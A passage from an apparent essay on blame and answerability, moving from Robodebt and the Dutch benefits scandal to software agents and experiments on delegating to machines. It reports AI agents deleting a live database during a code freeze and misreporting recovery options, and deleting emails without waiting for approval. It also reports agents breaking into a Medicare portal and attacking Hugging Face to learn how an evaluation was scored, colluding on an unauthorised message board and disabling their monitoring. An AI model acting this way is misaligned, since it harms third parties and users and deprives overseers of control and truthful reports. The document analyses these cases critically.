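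Many accusations began without the model, and it did not classify anyone as a fraudster. In 2013, after a scandal about Bulgarian gangs who had claimed Dutch benefits, the tax authority set up a team to pursue childminding agencies that it suspected of helping parents cheat. The team often suspected every parent who used one of these agencies. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven.

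The debts were so large because of how officials read the law. Suppose childcare cost a family €10,000 in a year, of which the state paid €9,000. If the parents could prove payment of only €900 of their own €1,000 share, they had to repay the whole €9,000, not just the part corresponding to the missing €100. Officials also refused affordable repayment plans to parents whom they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

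Neither scheme supports Matthias's worry about machines whose errors nobody can foresee. The Dutch model was opaque to the officials who used it, which is a reason to blame them less for trusting a particular score. But people wrote the repayment rule, could see what it did to families, and could have changed it. Robodebt was opaque only to the people who received its letters.

### What the governments took and what they paid back

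Under Robodebt, the Australian government raised unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest settlement. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it agreed to refund the money and cancel the debts, and in 2021 a court approved a further settlement of A$112 million.

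The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and two claimants tried to reopen the settlement. On 23 June 2026, the court approved a new agreement under which the government will pay up to another $548.5 million. Of this, $475 million is compensation. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. Some can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, while others can ask for an individual assessment. If a Robodebt contributed to someone's death, that person's close relatives can claim for psychiatric illness.

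In early 2021 the Dutch government thought that about 26,000 parents were victims, and it promised each at least €30,000. It has since recognised more than 40,000, and compensating them will cost billions of euros.

### Who approved the schemes and what they knew

Australia's Department of Human Services paid the benefits and devised Robodebt, while its Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, received a briefing stating that the law would have to change. He signed it and told the departments to develop the idea together. The final proposal didn't mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

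According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), part of the explanation is that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, deliberately misled officials at Social Services by telling them the revised scheme would not use averaging. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* adds that he knew his department could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, so the scheme could not work without averaging.

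Others had many chances to stop it. By January 2017 newspapers had covered many people with demonstrably false debts, and reports had linked the scheme to a suicide. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, responded by using claimants' information in the media to discourage criticism, which Holmes called an abuse of power. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, misled the ombudsman investigating the scheme. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but Human Services corrected only the individual cases and kept the method. In 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government gave up only in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser had also concluded that averaging was unlawful.

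Morrison told the Royal Commission he had understood averaging to be an established practice. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes the passage in which Holmes rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had told him so. Stuart Robert, the minister when the scheme ended, admitted making false statements in its defence. He said that he had "a massive personal misgiving" but that he was still a cabinet minister (The New Daily, *Stuart Robert admits to making false statements to support robodebt scheme*, 2023).

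In the Netherlands, Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired the ministerial committee that led the campaign against fraud from 2013. Junior finance ministers, among them Eric Wiebes, oversaw the tax authority. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted reprehensibly towards the Eindhoven families and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020, when she testified about it to a parliamentary inquiry. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation in August 2017. Lodewijk Asscher, who had been responsible for childcare policy as social affairs minister, later said he had not known that the tax authority was wrongly hunting thousands of families.

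### What happened to the Australians whom Holmes named

Holmes criticised ministers and officials by name. In a sealed chapter she referred some of them for further investigation. She referred Morrison and five officials to the anti-corruption commission. In March 2026 the commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because some of their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

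An official cleared of corruption could still have acted badly. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services, had breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times, but she had already left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that former officials could face a formal disciplinary finding.

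All the investigations had ended by the time the sealed chapter came out in March 2026. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) quotes Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who lost $11,500 from her bank account overnight although she had agreed to a payment plan. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

The two commissions disagree about Morrison. Holmes found that Morrison should have asked why the legal problem had disappeared. He had learned only weeks earlier that the law would have to change, and he knew the scheme still used averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission, that ministers had to rely on their departments' assurances, and that officials would have reassured him if he had asked.

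The volume of work is a fair point, but the last argument depends on whom Morrison asked. The anti-corruption commission itself found that Wilson still believed for some time after late February 2015 that the scheme did not use averaging. If she had told Morrison that, he would have had reason to suspect a problem, because he understood that the scheme did use averaging. Asking might not have stopped Robodebt, but it had a better chance of doing so than the commission allowed.

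The commission was mainly concerned with whether Morrison had been dishonest, a much narrower question than whether he had been careful enough. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the 2021 settlement, had made a similar distinction. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. Courts that tried commanders for their troops' crimes also struggled with the difference between what people knew and what they should have known.

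### Ministerial responsibility and resignation

In countries with parliamentary government, ministers answer to parliament for what their departments do. The National Anti-Corruption Commission explains that an elected official must be answerable for each decision "regardless of whether the elected official is personally at fault". This convention, ministerial responsibility, resembles Kiener's strict answerability, but it comes with the office, so a new minister must answer for a scheme that a predecessor approved. Kiener would hold her answerable only if she had contributed to the harm.

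A minister who changes jobs can therefore stop being answerable in one sense and remain answerable in the other. Morrison left the social services portfolio in September 2015, before most of the letters went out, and no longer had to answer for it as its minister. On Kiener's view, he still has to answer for Robodebt because he sponsored it in Cabinet and had a duty to guard against harm to claimants.

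*Unprecedented Injustice*, the Dutch parliamentary inquiry's report of December 2020, concluded that the tax authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also criticised the cabinet, parliament and the courts. The whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte said that the state had treated innocent people as criminals and destroyed their lives, and that the cabinet was responsible.

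By resigning, the ministers seem to have accepted responsibility for their offices. They were not all admitting personal fault, since some had never had anything to do with benefits. Most of them lost little, though, because an election was already due in March and they stayed on as caretakers until a new government took over. Rutte's party won the most seats, and he remained prime minister until 2024. The resignation also spared the cabinet a motion of no confidence.

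Wiebes, by then the economy minister, left at once rather than stay on as a caretaker. Asscher had withdrawn as Labour Party leader the day before the cabinet fell. These departures come closer to accepting personal fault, although Asscher still maintained that he had not known what was happening.

The resignation also did not give the parents an answer. A minister can lose his post without explaining why he ignored a warning. Parents learned more from the inquiry's hearings two months earlier, where ministers had to explain themselves.

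In Australia, no government resigned over Robodebt. The governing coalition lost the May 2022 election, and its successor set up the Royal Commission. That new government later wrote that its political opponents, the ministers of the former government, "bear ultimate responsibility" for the scheme.

Riotact reports that Robert told the Royal Commission he took "absolute responsibility as part of cabinet solidarity", the rule that ministers publicly support Cabinet decisions. But he also used this rule to explain why he had made false statements about the debts. Holmes replied that nothing compels ministers to say things they know to be false. Those statements were his own, unlike the scheme, for which he shared responsibility with the rest of the Cabinet as part of his job.

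### When dirty hands are an excuse

Some political wrongs may be unavoidable. In "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973), the philosopher Michael Walzer imagines a politician who opposes torture and wins an election by promising to end a colonial war. He then learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital, due to explode within a day, and that a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. He orders his men to torture the prisoner.

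Walzer thinks the order may be the right decision and still do the prisoner wrong. The politician should then feel guilty, and his guilt is a sign that he still cares about the principle he broke. But Walzer thinks private suffering is not enough. He prefers the revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill for a cause they believe in and accept execution afterwards. A leader with dirty hands should be punished too, though Walzer admits we have no authority that could reliably do it.

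Like the doctor who chose Joan over Peter, the politician has made a justified choice that leaves moral residue, whether he should feel guilt or only regret. A minister can appeal to dirty hands only if he had a good enough reason for the wrong he did.

Governments need money for hospitals and schools, and no method of finding overpayments will spare every innocent person a worrying letter. If a careful minister chose the most accurate method she could afford, and some honest people were still accused, she might owe them an apology even though she made no mistake.

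The people who created Robodebt were not in her position, because they could have asked employers for payslips, as officials had done for years, or asked parliament to change the law. Holmes suggests that parliament would have resisted, which explains why someone might have wanted to avoid asking but does not justify avoiding it. The savings Robodebt was meant to produce never came, and the government has had to refund what it took and agree to pay up to $660 million more.

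The early years of the Dutch case are less clear. An official who made a family repay €9,000 in 2015 could believe that the law left no choice, and the country's highest administrative court agreed. An official who hated doing this resembles Jameton's nurses more than Walzer's politician. But the managers who received Palmen's memo in 2017 knew that their own lawyer thought the Eindhoven families deserved compensation. Their failure to act on that good advice was an ordinary fault, not a tragic choice between the parents and some greater good.

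Talking about tragic regret makes this kind of fault harder to see. If a minister says that every option was terrible, people may stop asking what the other options were. If he says the consequences were unintended, they may not ask whether anyone had warned him. Suppose Williams's lorry driver had ignored two letters from a mechanic about his brakes. He could truthfully say that he never meant to hit the child and would regret it for the rest of his life, but he would still be to blame because he had ignored the letters.

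Three weeks after Holmes reported, Morrison (2023), in *Speech to Parliament on the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, expressed "deep regret for the impacts of these unintended consequences" and completely rejected her findings against him. The government intended to use averaging to raise debts against people who failed to explain a discrepancy, though Morrison may not have intended people to suffer or to pay money they didn't owe. Calling the harm an unintended consequence makes it sound like a side effect, when much of it came from the scheme working as its designers had planned.

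His regret would be inadequate even if the anti-corruption commission was right that he was not at fault, because agent-regret would still fit him, as it fits the hospital manager. In the speech, though, he regretted the scheme's effects much as any member of parliament might have, and insisted that he had played no role in running it. He also said that it would probably never have gone ahead if officials had shown him their legal advice. That may be true, but the briefing he signed had already warned him that the law would have to change. He could have told the people who received the letters that he wished he had asked what had become of that warning before he took the scheme to Cabinet. He could have said this without accepting that he was dishonest, or even that most ministers would have done better.

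## Software agents that act for a person or a company

Robodebt did what its designers planned, and anyone who worked through the formula could have predicted the false debts. People who use software agents often approve something much vaguer, a goal such as building a database or clearing an inbox. The agent then works out the steps, possibly hundreds of them, and carries them out. If one step does serious harm, or many harmless-looking steps do harm together, there may be no moment when a person approved it. The lieutenant who reviewed drone footage at least saw each group of people before the gunners fired.

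Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, explains the problem as a mismatch of levels. Users authorise a task in ordinary language, security settings control single operations such as running a command, and the harm appears in the outcome. A log might record that a user approved 47 operations but not where they were leading. Engineers at Amazon had authorised a tool to help them write code. It deleted and rebuilt a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage, though nobody had authorised it to judge that this was the right repair.

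Huang draws on a Google DeepMind proposal to argue that someone who can't formally specify the expected outcome has given the agent a licence rather than a task. Few people could meet this standard even with a human assistant, because qualities such as tact can't be formally specified. The idea of a licence is still useful, because a person who grants a broad one has chosen to leave more to the agent and so has more to explain if it goes wrong.

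### The Replit agent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's agent, which writes and runs code. He had authorised it to build a prototype on top of a database of business contacts. He had also ordered a freeze on all changes and, SFist (2025) reports, told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. According to Tom's Hardware, he still seemed positive about the product at the end of the eighth day. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database.

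Huang puts the loss at 1,206 executives' records and says the agent also created 4,000 fake users. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

Huang's description of the deletion as the product of many plausible operations that nobody challenged fits Amazon's outage better. Deleting a database during a freeze is a single step, and Lemkin had forbidden it. His instruction was right, but nothing in the software enforced it. The same thing happened to a researcher at Meta who told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and then wait for her. It deleted them anyway, and she had to shut the program down by hand.

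Earlier in the trial, Lemkin had asked the agent to email him an apology, which he thought contained lies or half-truths. When he asked about the deletion, its response included an admission and the explanation that it "panicked". This is the imitation of regret that Schiavi described, and it could have misled Lemkin if he relied on it to find out what had happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized for the company. He called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible, and he did not suggest that Lemkin should have written clearer instructions. NDTV reports that he offered a refund and promised an investigation. Replit also began to separate customers' live databases automatically from their development databases.

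Lemkin was both the authoriser and the main victim, so he had little reason for agent-regret. According to The Stack, he wrote that he knew Replit was a flawed tool, but asked how anyone could use it for real work if it ignored orders. Suppose the database had held a clinic's appointments, and patients had missed treatment. His instructions in capital letters would have been a good defence against some of the blame, but the patients could still have asked why he gave a product he was trying out access to their appointments.

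### Instructions beforehand, inspection afterwards

Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can oversee an agent properly by approving its steps. In their main example, a research leader's agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each one, she might as well do the work herself, and if she only looks at totals, she will miss what matters. They propose that she control the agent mainly before it starts and after it finishes.

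Beforehand, she writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content:

- what the agent is to achieve, and which aims come first if they conflict
- what it may and may not do, and with whose data
- the values and commitments it should weigh where the rules don't settle a case
- the conditions under which it must stop and hand the matter back to her

Afterwards, she compares what the agent did with the agenda, revises the agenda, and lets the agent continue.

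Suppose that over one week the agent declines several meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, because the hour is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. It also sends an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents, each time for a sensible reason, and confidential work spreads much further than she would have allowed. She finds this out only by looking at the whole week. She had never written down that students matter more than journalists, because a supervisor takes it for granted. A human secretary would probably have learned it from working with her, or she could have explained it and checked that he understood. She can't count on either with an agent, so she has to put it in writing.

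The neglected student can demand an answer from her. She might justify the refusals, or concede that the agenda was inadequate but offer an excuse. She might deny that the agent caused the harm, or that guarding against it was part of her role. If she can't truthfully do any of these, she should acknowledge what happened or apologise. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct which factors determined the agent's decisions. Baum and colleagues hold her answerable even if she took all the right precautions, because she had the chance to take them.

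They distinguish four combinations of fault and failure, which the research group can illustrate.

| What went wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda and inspection were reasonable, but harm happened anyway | A draft leaks through a kind of exchange that had never come up before | The research leader, without blame |
| She was careless in writing the agenda, inspecting the results or revising the agenda | She never mentions confidentiality, or never looks at the refused meetings | The research leader, who may also be to blame |
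| The software failed to carry out a reasonable agenda | She puts students first, but the agent keeps refusing them | The software's provider |
| Several agents or several people in charge were involved | Her agent and a journalist's agent make an arrangement that neither owner expected | Baum and colleagues leave this open |

The research leader is still answerable in the third case. Baum and colleagues say that she and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm. The student can ask the provider why the agent ignored its instructions, and ask her why she left his supervision to an agent. If she reads the log in the first week, sees the agent refusing students against her instructions, and keeps using it for another month, the provider's failure becomes her fault too.

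On this scheme, the deletion of Lemkin's database was mainly a failure of the software to carry out a reasonable agenda. But the false report about recovery illustrates why an overseer who reads only an agent's account of its work is not inspecting the work. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when the computer's records showed otherwise.

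### Luck and oversight for show

Baum and colleagues accept that a research leader who writes an agenda still depends on luck, but they think the luck is of a different kind. She now depends on her agenda happening to cover the situations that come up, rather than on the agent happening to behave well on a given day. A critic might say that this turns bad luck into fault, because any gap in the agenda will look like negligence once it has harmed somebody. Baum and colleagues reply that she is answerable whether or not she was lucky. Luck can affect what answer she can give, but she still has an excuse if she couldn't have been expected to see the gap.

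This protects her from unfair blame, but her answerability still depends partly on luck. If two research leaders' agendas have the same gap but only one leader's agent leaks a draft, only that leader has a wronged collaborator to face, just as only one of the two majors had bereaved families to answer.

Baum and colleagues also worry that agendas, logs and inspection schedules can produce "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does. They think their account makes the pretence easier to recognise, because a real agenda gives reasons as well as rules, and a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions as well as filing records. Pretending to oversee an agent also doesn't make anyone less answerable. They admit that none of this prevents the pretence. Recognising it requires somebody outside who can see the records and ask about them. The student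 will soon discover whether his supervisor read the log, but a member of the public has no such access to a company.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an unreleased model, and an agent running on it had the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get unpublished data from a national health institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

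OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public later that month and complained about how long OpenAI had taken to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

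OpenAI accepted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to appear. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Kwon described the breaches as accidental and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". It would now notify those affected immediately, and it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

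They were accidental in that nobody at OpenAI wanted them, but this doesn't mean nobody should have expected them. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. This explains how the breach could happen, but it is a poor excuse, because fewer safeguards are reasonable for an internal model only if it can't reach anyone outside the company. OpenAI decided both what the safeguards were and what the model could reach.

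Part of the delay was a failure of inspection, since OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach until some time before 12 August. But it then knew for at least four weeks without telling anyone in Australia, which better inspection would not have fixed. Baum and colleagues describe answerability as exposure to a demand from the people affected, but Services Australia could not demand an answer about a breach it had never heard of. They do say that those people should be able to see what the agent did, which seems to imply a duty to tell them. That duty deserves more prominence, because without it a company can avoid answering by keeping quiet.

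### The attack on Hugging Face and California's suit

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had authorised an evaluation of experimental models' cybersecurity skills, but not an attack on another company. According to California's legal complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over about two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets, and concluded that they were looking for the answers to the evaluation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. On either account, the attack grew out of the goal of doing well in a test.

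OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and in a report on 26 August it acknowledged that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance (an interference with rights the community shares). Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation, and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

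*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". If Bonta is right, OpenAI was at fault and doesn't merely owe an explanation. His complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The gap is evidence about the company's openness, but only incidents that OpenAI knew of before the attack bear on whether it should have expected one.

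The Medicare breach came before the attack, but OpenAI discovered it afterwards, in a review the attack prompted. If someone had inspected the June runs in June, OpenAI would have known that an agent with an ordinary research task had broken into a government website, and could have tightened its controls before giving hundreds of agents a hacking test. The review covered billions of runs, so nobody could have read them all. But Baum and colleagues hold that even complete records do not count as inspectable if there are too many for a person to read. The number of runs was a reason to start fewer or confine them better, and it does not excuse missing one.

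OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. His complaint may be a good reason for Bonta to look at other laboratories too, but it doesn't help OpenAI on foreseeability, because OpenAI had reason to expect a problem that the whole industry has recognised. The court has not yet ruled on any of these points.

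### When the authoriser is a company

Baum and colleagues restrict their account to one person in charge of one or more agents. They say the account would need further work to cover agents that negotiate with one another, several people who share oversight, or an institution in charge. OpenAI's incidents have most of these features.

They derive the research leader's duties from her roles, such as supervisor and colleague. At a company, one employee may choose the tasks, another may decide which safeguards internal models need, and others may build the isolated test environment or read the logs. With billions of runs, possibly no employee read the request about medical spending before the agent received it. In that case, the person who came closest to authorising the run is whoever approved running that many agents with that much supervision. Lemkin could point to Replit, but OpenAI built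 the models it was testing, so it has no outside provider to share responsibility for the failure of its software.

Writing an agenda and inspecting the logs are both harder when there are many agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. An agenda written for one agent may not cover what it should do with a suggestion from another. An inspector who reads one log at a time might see only a small contribution to the attack, much as the research leader would see only one refused meeting. Somebody needs to review all the agents together, using records that the agents cannot alter. Boone reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI had found that agents it used internally could disable their monitoring.

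If nobody can do that job, the rule that Baum and colleagues propose for systems nobody can oversee applies, which is to postpone using them. A developer's need to learn about dangerous abilities is a good reason to test them, but not where a failure of isolation would let the agents reach people who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face and Services Australia had no role in the tests and no chance to protect themselves.

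A company can owe an explanation, as Uber did after Elaine Herzberg's death. Kwon gave part of OpenAI's explanation in Sydney, and he could apologise and promise changes on the company's behalf. But the Australians are also owed an explanation from the people who decided how well to isolate internal models and how soon to read the logs, because those people know what they considered and what they left out. If they were careless, guilt is appropriate. An employee who chose the medical spending task, by contrast, would have asked a harmless question. She could regret that it led to a break-in without thinking she should have asked a different one.

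## Experiments on guilt when people delegate to machines

It could be fitting for an OpenAI employee who chose a harmless research task to regret that it led to a break-in, but people do not always feel what is fitting. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people feel less responsible after handing a decision to a machine, and whether others hold them less responsible. Danaher's hope that machines can spare doctors the burden of tragic choices depends on both effects.

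The experiments are hard to compare because the researchers measured different things. Some asked people how they felt or whom they blamed, some let the person affected reward or punish the decision-maker, and some only recorded what people chose to do. Choices alone don't show how guilty people feel, because someone who cheats more through a machine may feel less guilty, or may feel just as guilty and want the money anyway.

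### An early result about punishment

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whether to rely on their own answers or delegate. If the answer to one randomly chosen puzzle was right, another participant got a bonus. Seventy-six people could delegate to a fellow participant, and 73 to an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake then said how much they would add to the decider's pay, or take from it, in each possible case, up to 40 units (€4).

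When the answer was wrong, people gave an average of 8.5 units to deciders who had relied on themselves and 13.0 to those who had delegated to the algorithm, a difference of about 44 cents. Delegating to a person made almost no difference (7.3 units against 8.3). When the answer was right, delegators in both groups received about as much as deciders who had relied on themselves.

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines, but they measured how generous the affected person was and never asked the deciders how they felt. That result is also weaker than it looks, because they tested the two groups separately. A difference that is statistically significant in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

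The deciders don't seem to have delegated to avoid blame. About 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, a gap that could easily be chance. People mostly delegated when they thought they had made many mistakes themselves, and delegating then was in the other participant's interest.

### Less responsibility, or a better opinion of the machine

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), gave each divider $10 and the option of having ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35 per cent of dividers chose to involve ChatGPT, even though this made the experiment take much longer, and they gave away significantly less. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program followed the same steps, so the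 distance an intermediary put between the players cannot explain the result.

People with more concern for others, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which counts against the explanation that selfish people were simply keener to use it. Tontrup and Sprigman infer that the AI made it morally easier to keep the money. Dividers who thought the AI bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to use it. These results are good evidence that some people treat an AI as able to take on responsibility, but the moral relief is an inference from how they divided the money.

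Feier and colleagues report that in an earlier dictator game by Strobel and Kirchkamp, players who shared a decision with a machine did not differ significantly in guilt or perceived responsibility from players who shared it with people. A machine may therefore relieve people of some guilt, but no more than a human partner would.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied 5,639 people who had nothing to gain personally. Participants could keep the default, a $5 donation that would buy one child a mosquito net, or switch to a $7 donation that would give seven children vitamin A. Both can save small children's lives. The researchers carried out the choices of about one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got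 the money.

In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17 per cent delegated when they could use an AI and 7 per cent when they could use a person. In a second, with about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, 28 per cent delegated when they could use an AI and 18 per cent when they could use a person. Most people in earlier surveys had said they did not want machines making moral decisions, but people seem to object less when the difficult decision is their own.

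The second experiment also compared real donations with hypothetical ones. When the donation was real, people delegated more often to the AI (30 per cent, against 26 when it was hypothetical) and less often to a person (16 per cent against 21). Hüholt and Szech suggest that if a human has to decide, people feel they should do it themselves, whereas an AI seems like a different kind of procedure.

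Participants then reported how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt and whether they thought they had a moral obligation to decide. On a five-point scale that combined the answers, people who delegated scored 0.76 points lower than people who decided for themselves, and those who delegated to the AI scored a further 0.24 points lower. This is direct evidence about feelings, but it doesn't establish that delegating caused them, because people who felt little responsibility to begin with may have been more willing to delegate. To test for causation, researchers would have to randomly assign people to delegate or decide for themselves.

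The reasons people gave in the first experiment suggest that more of them delegated to the AI than to a person mainly because they thought it would make a better decision, not because they wanted to escape responsibility. Thirty people gave the better decision as their reason for choosing the AI, but only one gave it for choosing a person. The percentages that Hüholt and Szech report imply that similar numbers said they wanted to hand over responsibility, with 13 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI and 12 of the 27 who delegated to a person giving this reason.

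They had no evidence for this belief, because the researchers had told them nothing about the AI. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so at best it would do what people like them had done.

Hüholt and Szech think the belief is partly self-serving. In the second experiment, everyone rated how well an AI could make moral decisions. Among people who could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 either way. The researchers had assigned people to these groups at random, so facing a real decision with an AI at hand seems to have improved people's opinion of AI. When nobody knows how good the AI is, people have room to believe whatever makes delegating look sensible. Economists call this "moral wiggle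 room".

The random assignment makes this finding stronger than the one about felt responsibility, but the effect is small, and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale. People with a real decision to make may also just have thought harder about what an AI could do. But the hospital manager's justification for the sepsis system depends on her belief that it works well. If wanting to be rid of a decision makes people overrate AI systems, she had more reason to run the trial than she may have realised.

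### Cheating without having to ask for it

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues measured how often people cheat. Participants watched ten die rolls, reported the number for each, and earned that many cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

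In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to instruct a machine to report them, in one of three ways. In the second, with 801 people, those offered a machine could refuse it, and about half did. The people who used the machine were about equally honest in both experiments.

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
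| Wrote a rule saying what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability. To cheat with a rule, a participant has to write an instruction to lie, such as reporting a one as a six. To cheat with the dial, she only has to turn it towards profit, and the machine works out which rolls to change. She can then tell herself, or anyone who asks, that she never told it to misreport anything.

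The participants probably knew roughly how their machines would behave. Most people in a separate group, shown the same sets of example reports, correctly predicted how a machine trained on each set would act. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, Köbis says people are more willing to delegate dishonesty "when they don't have to say it outright".

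Vague instructions cannot fully explain the cheating, because a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules also cheated, five times the rate among people who reported for themselves. The researchers had not expected this. Having something else make the false report seems to make cheating easier even when the instruction is clear.

The figure for the dial needs some care because the researchers counted any of its seven settings short of complete accuracy as at least partly cheating. Someone who left it near the middle may have been unsure what it did. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported amounts instead, and the results for the dial held when they relabelled its ends.

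How people could instruct the delegate seems to have mattered more than whether it was a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the machine to cheat more than the human. In a similar study about tax, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, people intended the machine to declare 83 per cent of their income and the human 85 per cent.

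Human agents carried out only 42 per cent of requests for full cheating on the die rolls, even though they lost money by refusing, while the language model GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. A human assistant may well refuse a bad instruction on moral grounds, and a person who delegates to a compliant machine instead loses much of that protection.

The experiments don't establish that the people who cheated felt less guilty. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions at the end of each study but found no clear pattern. The experiments are better evidence about temptation. An executive who tells a software agent to reduce the cost of insurance claims, and leaves it to work out how, is using something very like the dial. If the agent rejects valid claims, she can truthfully say that she never asked it to, but she may have chosen that instruction so that she could say this.

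### People who followed orders and felt worse

These results suggest that people find a harmful act easier the further they are from it. Malter, Kim and Metcalfe (2021) expected a similar pattern in *Feelings of Culpability* but found the opposite. In five experiments, 1,490 people imagined either programming a self-driving car to protect its rider or pedestrians in a crash, or being a mayor with a hard choice about COVID-19. Some could decide for themselves, while others had orders from a superior, such as the company's chief executive. After learning that people had died as a result, those who had followed orders felt more culpable than those who had decided for themselves.

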